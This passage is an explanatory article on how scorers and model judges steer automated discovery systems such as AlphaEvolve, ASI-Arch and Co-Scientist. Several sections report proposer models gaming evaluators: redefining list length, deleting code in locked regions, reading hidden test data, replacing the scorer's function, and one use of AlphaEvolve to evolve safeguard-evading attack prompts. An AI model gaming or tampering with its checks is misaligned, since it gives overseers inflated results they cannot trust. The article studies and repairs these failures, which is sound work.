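# From human-written scorers to model-generated objectives in automated discovery systems

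## What does the evaluator do in an automated discovery system?

An automated discovery system is software that searches for new programs, designs, mathematical objects or hypotheses by generating candidates and testing them. In the systems that have drawn most attention since 2023, a large language model, the proposer, writes the candidates. A separate component, the evaluator (or scorer), scores each candidate, and the system keeps and builds on those that score well. One such system is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report that it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49. They also used it on Google's data centres, its chips and the training of its language models.

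AlphaEvolve builds on FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). FunSearch evolved a single Python function of ten or twenty lines against a single metric, using millions of model samples. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, handles several metrics at once and needs only thousands of samples.

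In both systems, most proposals can fail without spoiling the result. One problem FunSearch worked on was finding large "cap sets", collections of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, only four of 140 runs reached the new record of 512 points. Those four were enough because the evaluator could count the points and check that no three were on a line, so nobody had to trust the model.

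### The loop, step by step

1. The user supplies an initial program, which can be as crude as a few functions that return constants, and marks with comment lines the stretch of code that may change. The user also writes a function called `evaluate`, which returns one or more numbers for a program. Higher is better.
2. The system draws a parent program from its database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration. High scorers come up more often. In FunSearch the chance of drawing from a group of programs with score *s* is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature": at a high *T* the draws spread across the population, and at a low *T* they concentrate on the top.
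3. The system puts these programs, their scores and the user's instructions into a prompt. The language model replies with a change to the parent, usually a passage of existing code to find and new code to put in its place.
4. The system applies the change and runs the resulting child program. In the version that Google sells to customers this happens inside an isolated test environment, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.
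5. The `evaluate` function scores the child. The user can arrange tests of rising difficulty, so that weak programs drop out before the expensive ones begin.
6. The child and its scores go into the database, and the next round starts from step 2.

The score guides the search as well as determining the final winner. FunSearch splits its population into separate "islands", and every four hours it empties the half whose best programs score lowest and reseeds them with programs from the surviving islands. It also orders the parent programs in each prompt from lowest to highest score. The language model's weights stay frozen during a FunSearch run, so all the progress is stored in the database, and the score controls what stays there. Novikov and colleagues tested how much this accumulation contributes by repeatedly giving the model the same initial program instead, and results got worse on both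 tasks they tried.

### An example: 50 vertices and no short cycles

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain AlphaEvolve with a small problem from graph theory. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some pairs of which have a line (an edge) between them. The task is to find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible, but with no triangles and no four-cycles, meaning closed loops through three or four vertices. The score is the number of edges, with a penalty for each forbidden loop. Mehrabian, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Increasingly Large Extremal Graphs with AlphaZero and Tabu Search*, give an exact version for a graph *G*:

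score(*G*) = edges − triangles − four-cycles

A few cases, worked out by hand, show how it behaves.

| Graph on 50 vertices | Edges | Triangles | Four-cycles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vertex joined to the other 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Two groups of 25, with every possible edge between the groups | 625 | 0 | 90,000 | −89,375 |
| The Hoffman–Singleton graph, in which every vertex has seven neighbours | 175 | 0 | 0 | 175 |
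| The Hoffman–Singleton graph plus any one edge | 176 | 1 | 6 | 169 |

Illegal graphs also get a score, but Mehrabian and colleagues prove that an illegal graph, even one with many edges and only a few forbidden loops, cannot score higher than the best legal one. This is because deleting one edge from every triangle and four-cycle leaves a legal graph with at least as many edges as the original graph's score.

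That best legal graph has 175 edges. In a legal graph, two neighbours of a vertex can't be joined by an edge, because that would make a triangle, and they can't share another neighbour, because that would make a four-cycle. So if a vertex has seven neighbours and each of them has six others, that makes 1 + 7 + 42 = 50 distinct vertices, which is the whole graph. Averaging this kind of count over all vertices gives an upper bound of *n*√(*n* − 1)/2 edges for a legal graph with *n* vertices, which is exactly 175 when *n* = 50.

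In AlphaEvolve, the proposer writes Python programs that produce graphs, and the evaluator runs each program and scores its graph. The model may change anything inside the marked block, so it can start from a random graph and repair it, or build one from a symmetric pattern. It may not change anything outside the block, which includes the number 50, the code that counts triangles and four-cycles, the size of the penalty and the time limit. The markers are only comments, so something else has to enforce them. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) documents a run that altered supposedly locked code.

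Searching among programs requires model calls, each of which takes far more compute than flipping one edge of a graph. Georgiev and colleagues argue that the search is still worthwhile because many of the best mathematical objects, such as the Hoffman–Singleton graph, have short descriptions in code, while the many mediocre graphs on which an edge-by-edge search gets stuck often do not. For harder problems, they have the model write a search procedure. The evaluator runs that procedure for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores the best object it finds, so one slow model call leads to millions of fast trials.

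The formula stays the same no matter who or what is searching, though the choice of searcher affects how far the search gets. Mehrabian and colleagues used it with AlphaZero, a search method guided by a neural network, and with tabu search, a much older technique that flips one edge at a time and bars recent moves. Both beat the previous records at many sizes above 63 vertices, and the neural network gave no advantage over tabu search.

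The scorer's design can still make the target easier or harder to reach. Novikov and colleagues describe a stricter scorer for graph problems that checks for the required property and then returns the graph's size. If a strict check gives illegal graphs zero, a graph with 170 edges and a single triangle scores zero, whereas the penalty formula gives it 169, so the search can work on it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues likewise found that FunSearch works best when the score measures degrees of improvement rather than just pass or fail.

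### Four choices

Someone or something has to make four choices in any such system: which problem to work on, which metric defines success, how to score each candidate, and which results to accept. In the graph example, a person makes all four. A mathematician picks the problem, one of a family that Paul Erdős studied in 1975. The metric is the number of edges in a legal graph. The scoring rule is a separate choice, since the strict check and the penalty formula both serve that metric. Finally, the mathematician takes the best graph, recounts its cycles with independent code, compares the total with the bound of 175, and decides whether to accept it.

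Real projects divide the work similarly. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* explains that the commercial service provides the models, the program database and the selection of prompts, while the customer supplies the evaluator. Developing the evaluator can be the larger share of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

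In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), the mathematician Gergely Bérczi used AlphaEvolve on a simplified version of an open problem in geometry. The goal was to find a measure of complexity that keeps falling, allowing for some delay, as a procedure removes the badly behaved points of a shape. Bérczi chose 26 numerical features for the programs to use, assembled the test cases and designed the scoring, then revised all of this by hand over roughly eleven runs. One evolved function had a perfect score on 71 test cases until a counterexample turned up, and the test set grew to 100. Language models drafted much of the evaluation code, which Bérczi then checked and edited, so a person can evidently control how programs are scored without writing all the scoring code.

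Acceptance is often the least automated of the four. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. A human programmer reviews the winning program before it enters the library. The researchers would like an automatic check that the new code does the same thing as the old, but they call this an unsolved research problem.

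### Objective, proxy score and outside check

The objective is what the search is set to increase, whether stated in words or code. A proxy score is an easier or partial measure used in place of what people actually want. An outside check is a test, measurement or judgement that the system cannot edit or replace, such as a laboratory assay or a proof checker. In the graph problem, the score closely matches the goal because of the proof about illegal graphs, and the bound of 175 is an outside check.

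In most practical problems, the evaluator's score is only a proxy for the real goal. Novikov and colleagues looked for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They wanted to reduce stranded capacity, such as processor capacity that sits idle because a machine has run out of memory and can take no more jobs. The evaluator tried each rule in a simulator, using historical records of workloads and machines. The team then tested the winning rule on recent data that the search had not seen. This helps guard against a rule that merely fits the old records, but does little to detect errors in the simulator. After Google put the rule into service, measurements across its machines provided a check outside the simulator, showing that the rule recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

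An outside check can also be part of the loop. Gorantala and colleagues ran every candidate on physical chips, which the proposer could not alter, and scored it by its measured delay. Because fast encryption code is useless if it gives wrong answers, the evaluator also rejected any candidate that failed correctness tests or weakened the security settings.

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a gap in the evaluator without achieving the intended goal. Suppose the author of the graph scorer forgot to count four-cycles. The best possible score would then be 625, reached by the two groups of 25 in the table, because Mantel proved in 1907 that a triangle-free graph on *n* vertices has at most *n*²/4 edges. The search would maximize the score, but the mathematician would have no use for the result. Anyone who knew the bound of 175 would notice the error at once, but on a problem with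 no known bound, 625 would look like a major result. Evolution makes the problem worse because one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population, as *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Restricting the model to small edits helps, according to *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), but the problem is common. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), three of five scorers accepted programs that skip most of the task.

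### The narrow-system framing and the order of the handover

A diagram by Novikov and colleagues shows a human defining the "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out the "How?". This division suggests that AlphaEvolve might count as narrow AI, which usually means a system confined to a bounded task. The language model inside AlphaEvolve is not confined in that way, but the narrow-system framing holds that the discovery system as a whole is narrow because people have fixed and bounded what it optimizes. The AlphaEvolve paper does not use this framing and calls the system general-purpose. Testing the framing on a given system means asking who makes each of the four choices and what limits those choices.

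In newer systems, models are taking over more of the evaluation from people. First, a language model rates candidates, and its rating becomes part of the score. AlphaEvolve already offered this in 2025 as an option for qualities that are hard to capture in code, such as a program's simplicity. Next, models write the scoring code themselves. They then revise the objective, which adds a second loop: the inner loop searches for solutions, and the outer loop changes the goal. After that, models choose the problems. Finally, a model judges finished research and decides which results to accept.

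## How much does a human-written scorer settle?

Describing these systems as narrow assumes that people have fixed what the search optimizes. In the simplest case, a person writes a scorer before the run begins. The scorer determines which candidates survive, but the survivors may not be what that person wanted, and even expert users have often found such a mismatch.

### Google's rules for building a scorer

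Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* mainly advises AlphaEvolve customers to reduce whatever they care about to one number that rises as solutions get better. Anything the customer wants to keep small gets a minus sign, so a delay of 120 milliseconds becomes a score of −120. Code must compute the number for every candidate without human help, so AlphaEvolve cannot search on a problem where a person has to judge each solution. The scoring should also be deterministic, so that the same candidate always gets the same score.

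Google Cloud lists four ways to produce the score. The evaluator can apply a formula to the candidate's output, such as the total cost of a delivery plan. It can time the code on the hardware that will run it. It can run a simulation or replay recorded conditions, with fixed random seeds. If the candidate is a recipe for training a predictive model, the evaluator can train the model and test it on fresh data. Many projects guide the search with a method that needs little compute, then confirm the best candidates with one that needs more.

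Most goals mix several concerns. The simplest approach is to rescale the measures to comparable ranges and add them up with weights:

score = *w*₁ × accuracy − *w*₂ × delay − *w*₃ × memory

The weights act as exchange rates. If *w*₁ is twice *w*₂, one unit of extra accuracy offsets two units of extra delay. The customer has to choose the weights, often before knowing which trade-offs are available.

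The evaluator can instead return several separate scores. AlphaEvolve then keeps the best program on each metric, along with the programs that no other program beats on every metric. Google Cloud recommends three to five metrics at most, since one program is less likely to beat another on every metric as metrics are added. If the metrics were unrelated, one random program would beat another on both of two metrics a quarter of the time, on all of five one time in 32, and on all of ten one time in 1,024. With ten metrics, almost every program is unbeaten, so selection eliminates few of them.

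Correctness should not be a term in the sum. A wrong program should get a failure score no matter how fast it is or how little it costs to run, and Google Cloud calls this hard gate the primary defence against gaming the metric. But its *Evaluator implementation patterns* gives less strict advice, recommending partial credit, such as 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, and soft penalties even for hard constraints.

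The two recommendations clash if a program can make up for failed tests with better performance. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed multiplied by the speed-up. A program that fails one test in five but has a speed-up of 3 scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, which beats a correct program with a speed-up of 2, which scores 2. The clash disappears if every wrong program ranks below every correct one. For example, a wrong program could score −1 for each test it fails, while a correct program scores its speed-up, which is always above zero. The penalty formula in the 50-vertex graph problem is less strict, since it lets an illegal graph outrank some legal ones, but never the best.

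### Turning an expert's preferences into a formula

Some goals are hard to put into a formula. An architect may recognize a good floor plan on sight without being able to write down what makes it good. A language model could rate each plan against a written rubric, but Google Cloud advises against using such ratings directly as the live score because they are slow, noisy and quick to invite reward hacking. It recommends conjoint analysis, a technique best known from market research:

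1. Generate pairs of candidate outputs.
2. Have an expert pick the better one in each pair.
3. Fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical model of either-or choices, to the expert's picks.
4. Use the fitted model as the scorer.

In a common version of this model, each output *x* has a few measurable features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and its score is *s*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … The regression finds the weights that best predict the expert's picks through the formula

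probability that the expert prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))

Suppose the fit gives each window a weight of 0.8 and each metre of corridor a weight of −0.5. Plan A has six windows and ten metres of corridor, so it scores 4.8 − 5 = −0.2. Plan B has four windows and four metres of corridor, so it scores 3.2 − 2 = 1.2. The difference is 1.4, so the model predicts that the architect would pick B about 80% of the time. The search can score thousands of plans without consulting the architect again.

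The weights only summarize the architect's choices among the plans they saw. The formula gives a plan with 40 windows and no corridor a score of 32, although the architect never judged a plan like it. A search that maximizes the score will move toward such extremes. The architect could compare some of the search's highest-scoring plans and refit the model, but that would produce a new scorer for a new run.

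### How the scorer steers the search

As in the graph problem, credit for near misses helped with some of the 67 mathematical problems on which Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve. One of these problems is to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A continuous score based on distances made the search faster and more successful than a score that counted touching cylinders and gave illegal arrangements minus infinity.

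For example, two very long cylinders of radius 1 touch when their centre lines are exactly 2 apart. Pairs at distances of 2.5 and 2.1 both add nothing to the count, so the count gives no reason to prefer the second pair, even though it is nearly touching. A continuous measure such as (distance − 2)² falls from 0.25 for the first pair to 0.01 for the second.

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up. Some arose because the set-up included cheap language models that gave unreliable answers. Others came from "leaky" verifiers, which test a condition at a limited number of points when it has to hold everywhere. For example, an evaluator might check that a function is never negative by testing it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2π*x*) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it equals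 −1 halfway between them.

A limit on the function's steepness can close this kind of gap. If the test points are *h* apart, every point between them lies within *h*/2 of a test point. If the slope also never exceeds *L* in absolute value, a value of at least *Lh*/2 at every test point guarantees that the function stays non-negative between them. The cosine's slope reaches 2π, so it would need values of at least π at the whole numbers, which it doesn't have.

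A good scorer does not alone determine how far the search will get. Georgiev and colleagues twice used AlphaEvolve to look for the smallest possible set of points with a certain geometric property in a grid of *q*² points. In the first run, it found sets that leave out on the order of *q* log *q* points. In the second, the prompt mentioned that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, which is many more when *q* is large, and AlphaEvolve eventually found several such sets. The researchers also found that subject experts always got much better results from the system than other users did.

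### Exploits and their repairs

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and reported that reward hacking was a frequent failure. One participant found that the system had created a new type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluation function, but in Python, `len(x)` runs the length method that `x`'s type defines. A candidate that supplies its own type of list can therefore control the length that the evaluator receives. An evaluator can prevent this by accepting only Python's built-in types.

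A smaller edit caused the trouble in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. When a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word). An eviction policy saves memory by choosing which results to discard. The researchers tested policies that were supposed to discard 88% of the results while keeping the model's answers accurate. Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 when nothing was discarded.

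That looked suspicious, so the researchers checked which tokens the policies kept and found they had kept all of them. The proposer had deleted a short piece of code that cut the ranked list of tokens to the permitted number, and the evaluator never checked the length of the result. The researchers then required exactly the permitted number and treated any violation as invalid output. With the missing code restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best policy in the study scored 84.6.

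The same deletion turned up in the longer run, mentioned earlier, that altered supposedly locked code. By round 1,073 of 1,500, that run had found a legitimate policy that scored 90.7 at a slightly milder level of compression. At round 1,264, a policy that discarded nothing scored 95.6 and replaced it. The default prompt did not mention the markers around the editable code, and the software that applied the edits did not enforce them. The researchers propose to fix both problems and to have the evaluator detect policies that keep everything.

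In that study, the score without compression made the fake results easy to spot. Researchers at IBM found other exploits only when they re-ran old programs for the audit in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions efficiently. The top program scored about five times as high as the baseline by scheduling only three of them. Once the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300, one search method's advantage over independent sampling from the same model fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

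Only three of the 120 runs on that task ended with such a program in the lead. Even a few such runs matter, because people report the best result from many runs, and that is where an exploit will show up. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same trick.

Re-running a program does not expose every exploit. In a second task, programs planned data transfers across a network, and the simulator calculated the cost from network data that the program itself returned. A program could therefore lower its calculated cost by returning false data, and re-running it gave the same false figure. The researchers caught this by comparing the returned network with the real one. The third weak scorer accepted a server that answered 2% of requests, but the logs recorded the success rate, so a simple filter removed those programs. The evaluators for the two geometry tasks validated the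 output, and the audit found no exploits there. The audit recommends recording during the run how much of the task each candidate completes, which would make most of these checks unnecessary.

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, found similar holes in evaluators that they had taken over from earlier research.

| Task | Exploit | Score with the exploit | Best score without it | Repair |
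|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover a clean signal from a noisy one | Return two data points instead of the whole signal | 0.9259 | 0.7948 | Check the length of the output |
| Recover a clean signal from a noisy one | Replace the scorer's correlation function with one that returns a billion | 200,000,000 | 0.7948 | Run the candidate and the scorer in separate processes |
| Reorder table rows so that a language model can reuse earlier computation | Return one constant row over and over | 0.994 | 0.737 | Check that the output contains the original rows |
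| Balance a workload that the program cannot see in advance | Print the hidden workloads during scoring, then write the answers into later programs | 0.201 | 0.153 | Keep printed output out of the feedback to the search |

On the workload task, programs also read the hidden data directly from a file. Banning suspicious keywords did not stop them, because code can assemble a file path piece by piece. Making the data inaccessible to the programs solved the problem.

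More capable models may find more of these holes. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, the task was to pack 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex proposed the programs, 7.8% were hacks in one set-up and 16.6% in another. The smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini produced none. This is weak evidence for a general trend because it comes from one problem with two runs per set-up.

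The fix was a second coding agent that read each candidate's code and barred suspected hacks from becoming parents. Without it, runs with the stronger model reached scores above ten billion, while the best real packings score about 2.636. But using the agent did not produce a better packing than running the search without it and then discarding every score above 3. That cut-off cannot discard a valid packing. The circles cannot overlap, so their total area is at most 1, which means the 26 radii add up to at most √(26/π), or about 2.88.

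### People rewrite the scorer between runs

After repairs like these, the scorer at the end of a project is rarely the one it started with. The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* averaged more than 200 experiments each. They typically launched a short run, watched it, changed the set-up and started again, and left a run going for days only once the set-up seemed sound. The paper calls this process "intentmaking", because users work out what they want partly by seeing what the system does with their first attempt to describe it.

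One participant, for example, wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. The search stalled because the score changed only when the number of cuts did. The participant asked about partial scores but worried that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, much like the penalty for forbidden loops in the graph problem.

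Users can get help writing the scorer from a chat assistant, which turns a plain description of the problem into a starting program and an evaluation function. They can edit and test these before paying for a full run. At the test stage, a critique agent, also a language model, checks the set-up for patterns known to cause reward hacking. Its prompt lists patterns that the AlphaEvolve team compiled from its own experience.

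Participants found the critique agent helpful, and it caught common hacks before the search began. Hacks still appeared regularly during the runs, which is unsurprising because a list of known tricks offers little protection against new ones. The researchers describe many of their tools as simple first versions with limited evidence of effectiveness. One participant complained that asking the chat assistant to update one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code.

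Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, went through a similar cycle at Google DeepMind. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team used AlphaEvolve to search about 2,500 probe designs. They usually built an evaluator, did a small run, and checked measures the search was not optimizing. If those lagged behind the score, they found out why, fixed the evaluator and ran a larger search.

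They also used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompt for a model that tries to get past such safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced attacks so long that they crashed the server. The team changed the metric to count a missing response as a failure, which reduced the problem.

Noise was a subtler problem, because a probe's quality depends partly on the random numbers that start its training, so some designs score well by luck. If 2,500 equally good designs have scores that vary at random in a bell curve, the best-scoring one will on average appear about 3.5 standard deviations better than it is. Fixing the random numbers makes the scorer deterministic, but a design can still be lucky with those particular numbers. Kramár and colleagues trained each design several times during evaluation. Averaging the scores from four independent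 trainings, for instance, would halve the standard deviation of the noise and therefore the expected overstatement.

The team even changed its definition of a good probe after the AlphaEvolve run, settling on different error weights. The search had minimized the largest of several weighted error rates, with a weight of 200 on false alarms about ordinary requests and 4 on missed attacks, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% counted as much as missing 5% of attacks. The evolved design still did well under the new metric once the team had retrained it on its final data, with a test error of 2.53% against 3.53% for the type of probe the search started from.

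### What stays fixed during a run

A fixed scorer guarantees that every candidate in a run faces the same test and that the proposer cannot make the test easier when progress stalls. Researchers can also inspect the scoring rule afterwards and re-score old programs under a stricter one, as the IBM audit did. The guarantee holds only if candidates cannot interfere with scoring, and the replaced correlation function and the rewritten "locked" code show how easily it can fail.

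A scorer that nobody has tampered with can still rank a worse answer above a better one. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues repaired the length check in the signal task, they found that the perfect answer, the exact clean signal, scores only 0.727. The formula rewards smoothness and penalizes the real signal for its own ups and downs, so an answer that is too smooth can beat it. All five systems in their comparison scored higher than the clean signal under the repaired evaluator, from 0.7286 to 0.7948. The team left the formula unchanged to keep scores comparable with earlier work, so a higher score on this task does not necessarily mean a more accurate signal.

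## What changes when a model's opinion becomes part of the score?

In the first step of the handover, people still choose the problem and name the criteria, such as whether a design is elegant or a hypothesis is new, but a language model rates the candidates during the search. The model's ratings then determine what counts as "elegant" or "new" in each case.

A model judge can filter out weak candidates before an expensive test, give a rating that the system adds to a measured score, or replace measurement, so that the search keeps the candidates the judge rates highest. A bad filter loses some good candidates, but a bad judge that replaces measurement can send the whole search in the wrong direction.

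### A judge's mark inside a measured score

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, used judges both as a filter and as part of the score. Their system, ASI-Arch, looked for better forms of linear attention, a way of processing text in which the amount of computation grows in proportion to the text's length, rather than with the square of the length as in standard attention. ASI-Arch started from a human design called DeltaNet and ran 1,773 experiments, in which it wrote new designs, trained small models with them and tested the results.

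Before each new design is trained, a model compares the idea behind it with the five most similar earlier ones and rejects superficial variants. Code analysis and another model review then check for technical faults, such as giving the network access to words it has yet to predict. Rejected proposals go back for revision with specific comments.

A design that passes and trains successfully gets this score:

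fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in training loss) + σ(improvement on benchmarks) + judge]

Training loss measures the model's prediction errors, and both improvements are relative to DeltaNet. The σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The system discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large gain probably means the network has access to the answers.

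The judge gives each design a single mark *s* from 1 to 10, based on complexity, computational efficiency, elegance and novelty. Two human designs anchor the scale, with DeltaNet at 5 and its successor Gated DeltaNet at 10. The system converts the mark to (*s* − 1)/9, so DeltaNet gets 0.44 and Gated DeltaNet gets 1. These anchors are debatable because Gated DeltaNet did better on benchmarks at the small sizes used in the search, but at 1.3 billion parameters it averaged 50.46 against DeltaNet's 51.04.

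The three parts always have equal weight, but the judge gains influence as the search goes on because the measured parts pass through a sigmoid, which flattens at high values. If σ is the standard logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−*x*), raising *x* from 0 to 1 early in the search adds 0.231 to a measured part, while raising it from 3 to 4 later adds only 0.029. One more point from the judge always adds 0.111, so the same increase in *x* is worth about two of the judge's points early on and about a quarter of a point later.

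Xu and colleagues intended this, so that no single metric would dominate. After about 900 experiments the fitness score grew more slowly, although loss and benchmark results kept improving. The judge's marks rose steadily throughout, which the researchers take as evidence that the search moved toward more refined designs. But selecting for high marks would raise them even if the designs had only become better at scoring well with the judge. A run without the judge would help separate the two explanations, but the paper's comparisons vary other things, such as the source of background knowledge.

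The measured results are better evidence that the system worked. Of the 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet on both the measured and the judged parts of the score, the team tested about 150 in larger models, and 105 of them set new records under the team's test conditions. The team then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, the strongest human-designed competitor.

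One quality the judge was supposed to protect, speed, can be measured. The five large models trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet, processed prompts 41–48% more slowly and used 42–99% more memory. They processed prompts at close to Mamba2's speed, so the designs are still usable. During the search, an automatic monitor stopped only designs that trained at less than half of DeltaNet's speed, which left smaller slowdowns to the judge. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *ASI-Evolve* that the judge's marks penalize computationally demanding designs but cannot guarantee real-world speed.

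ASI-Evolve, the successor to ASI-Arch, makes the judge optional. When the team used it to design reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, they dropped the sigmoid and added weighted benchmark accuracy to the judge's marks, so a point from the judge is worth the same amount of accuracy at every stage. Ten algorithms beat the standard method in small-scale tests, and three still clearly beat it in a larger model.

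### When the judge is the only score

ASI-Evolve relied more heavily on a judge when searching for ways to clean language models' training text. A proper test of a cleaning strategy means training a model on the result, which takes too much compute to repeat for every candidate. The system instead applied each strategy to 500 documents and had a model compare 50 of them before and after cleaning. The model scored each pair from 1 to 10, and these scores guided the search.

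The team afterwards ran the expensive test, which was to train models on the text. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 44.13 across 18 benchmarks when trained on the cleaned text, compared with 40.17 when trained on the raw text. Four benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and medicine account for nearly nine-tenths of the total gain, and scores on six others fell. The judge's marks therefore led to better data overall, but not for every ability.

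Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses, goes further and ranks its candidates in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. A scientist describes the research goal in ordinary language and can add criteria. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. The system then works in a loop:

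1. One agent writes hypotheses, drawing on literature searches and simulated debates between experts.
2. A second agent reviews them and filters out those with serious flaws.
3. Surviving hypotheses enter the tournament with a rating of 1200. A ranking agent compares them in pairs, favouring pairs on similar topics and giving new and highly rated hypotheses more matches. For the leaders, the model simulates a debate of several turns and then picks a winner. Lower-ranked pairs get a single short comparison.
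4. Another agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses. The new versions enter as separate competitors, so a bad revision cannot overwrite a good original.
5. A further agent summarizes recurring criticisms, and the system adds the summary to the other agents' prompts.

### One match in the tournament

The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess. *ART* (2025), which describes a similar tournament for improving chatbot answers, gives the standard formulas. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*(A) and *R*(B), the expected result for A is

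*E*(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400))

After the match, A's new rating is

*R*(A) + *K* × (*S*(A) − *E*(A))

where *S*(A) is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* controls how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose a newcomer rated 1200 is compared with a leader rated 1400, and *K* is 32, a common value in chess. The newcomer's expected result is 1/(1 + 10^0.5) = 0.24. If the judge prefers the newcomer, its rating rises by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to 1224, and the leader's falls to 1376. If the judge prefers the leader, the leader gains only about 8 points and the newcomer loses the same amount.

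The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 regardless of how good the hypotheses are. A high rating therefore means only that the judge preferred a hypothesis to the others in the tournament, which can happen even if all of them are wrong.

The order of presentation can also influence the judge. With a simple comparison prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second. Gottweis and colleagues tested 2,000 pairs in both orders and found that the debate prompt almost eliminated this bias. With the debate prompt, the model also picked the correct idea more often when both candidates had high ratings.

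The team ran Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, to check whether higher-rated answers were correct more often. They were, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. The reviewing agent's scores were much less informative. A standard measure is the probability that a correct idea gets a higher score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. On ideas meant to rediscover recently published findings, this probability was 0.521 for the reviews, or 0.597 with the summary of recurring criticisms.

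Ratings rose with more computing time across 203 research goals, but human experts saw less of a difference. On 11 goals, experts ranked the outputs of Co-Scientist and three other models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, which is slightly better than the 2.5 that random ranking would give. Experts also scored it highest for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09 out of 5).

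### Laboratory tests of the top-ranked ideas

Laboratory experiments provide an outside check on Co-Scientist because the model's opinion cannot change their results. Gottweis and colleagues asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and for ways to treat liver scarring.

| Task | Candidates tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single drugs for leukaemia | Five, picked by experts from 30 top-ranked ideas | Three inhibited the cancer cells |
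| Single drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence in leukaemia | Three, picked by experts | One inhibited the cancer cells |
| Drug combinations for leukaemia | Seven | Five worked better together than expected in one cell line, three in another |
| Liver scarring | Three biological targets, picked by experts | Drugs against two of them reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |

In a separate test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

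The successful new leukaemia drug, KIRA6, shows how an idea can succeed for the wrong reason. Co-Scientist proposed it mainly for a cell line called MOLM-13, whose mutation was supposed to make the cells vulnerable. Halving the growth of those cells took a concentration of 1,750 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for the non-leukaemia control cells, so the drug was almost ten times weaker against its intended target than against the cells it should have spared. In a different leukaemia line, KG-1a, 10 nanomolar was enough. Gottweis and colleagues present the KG-1a result as a promising lead, and it may be one, but the judge had rated an argument mainly about MOLM-13.

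These experiments show that the system can produce ideas worth testing, but not how much the tournament contributed, because experts chose the single drugs and liver targets from the top of the list. To test the ranking, the team would also need to try some low-ranked ideas and compare success rates.

### How judges fail when a search optimizes against them

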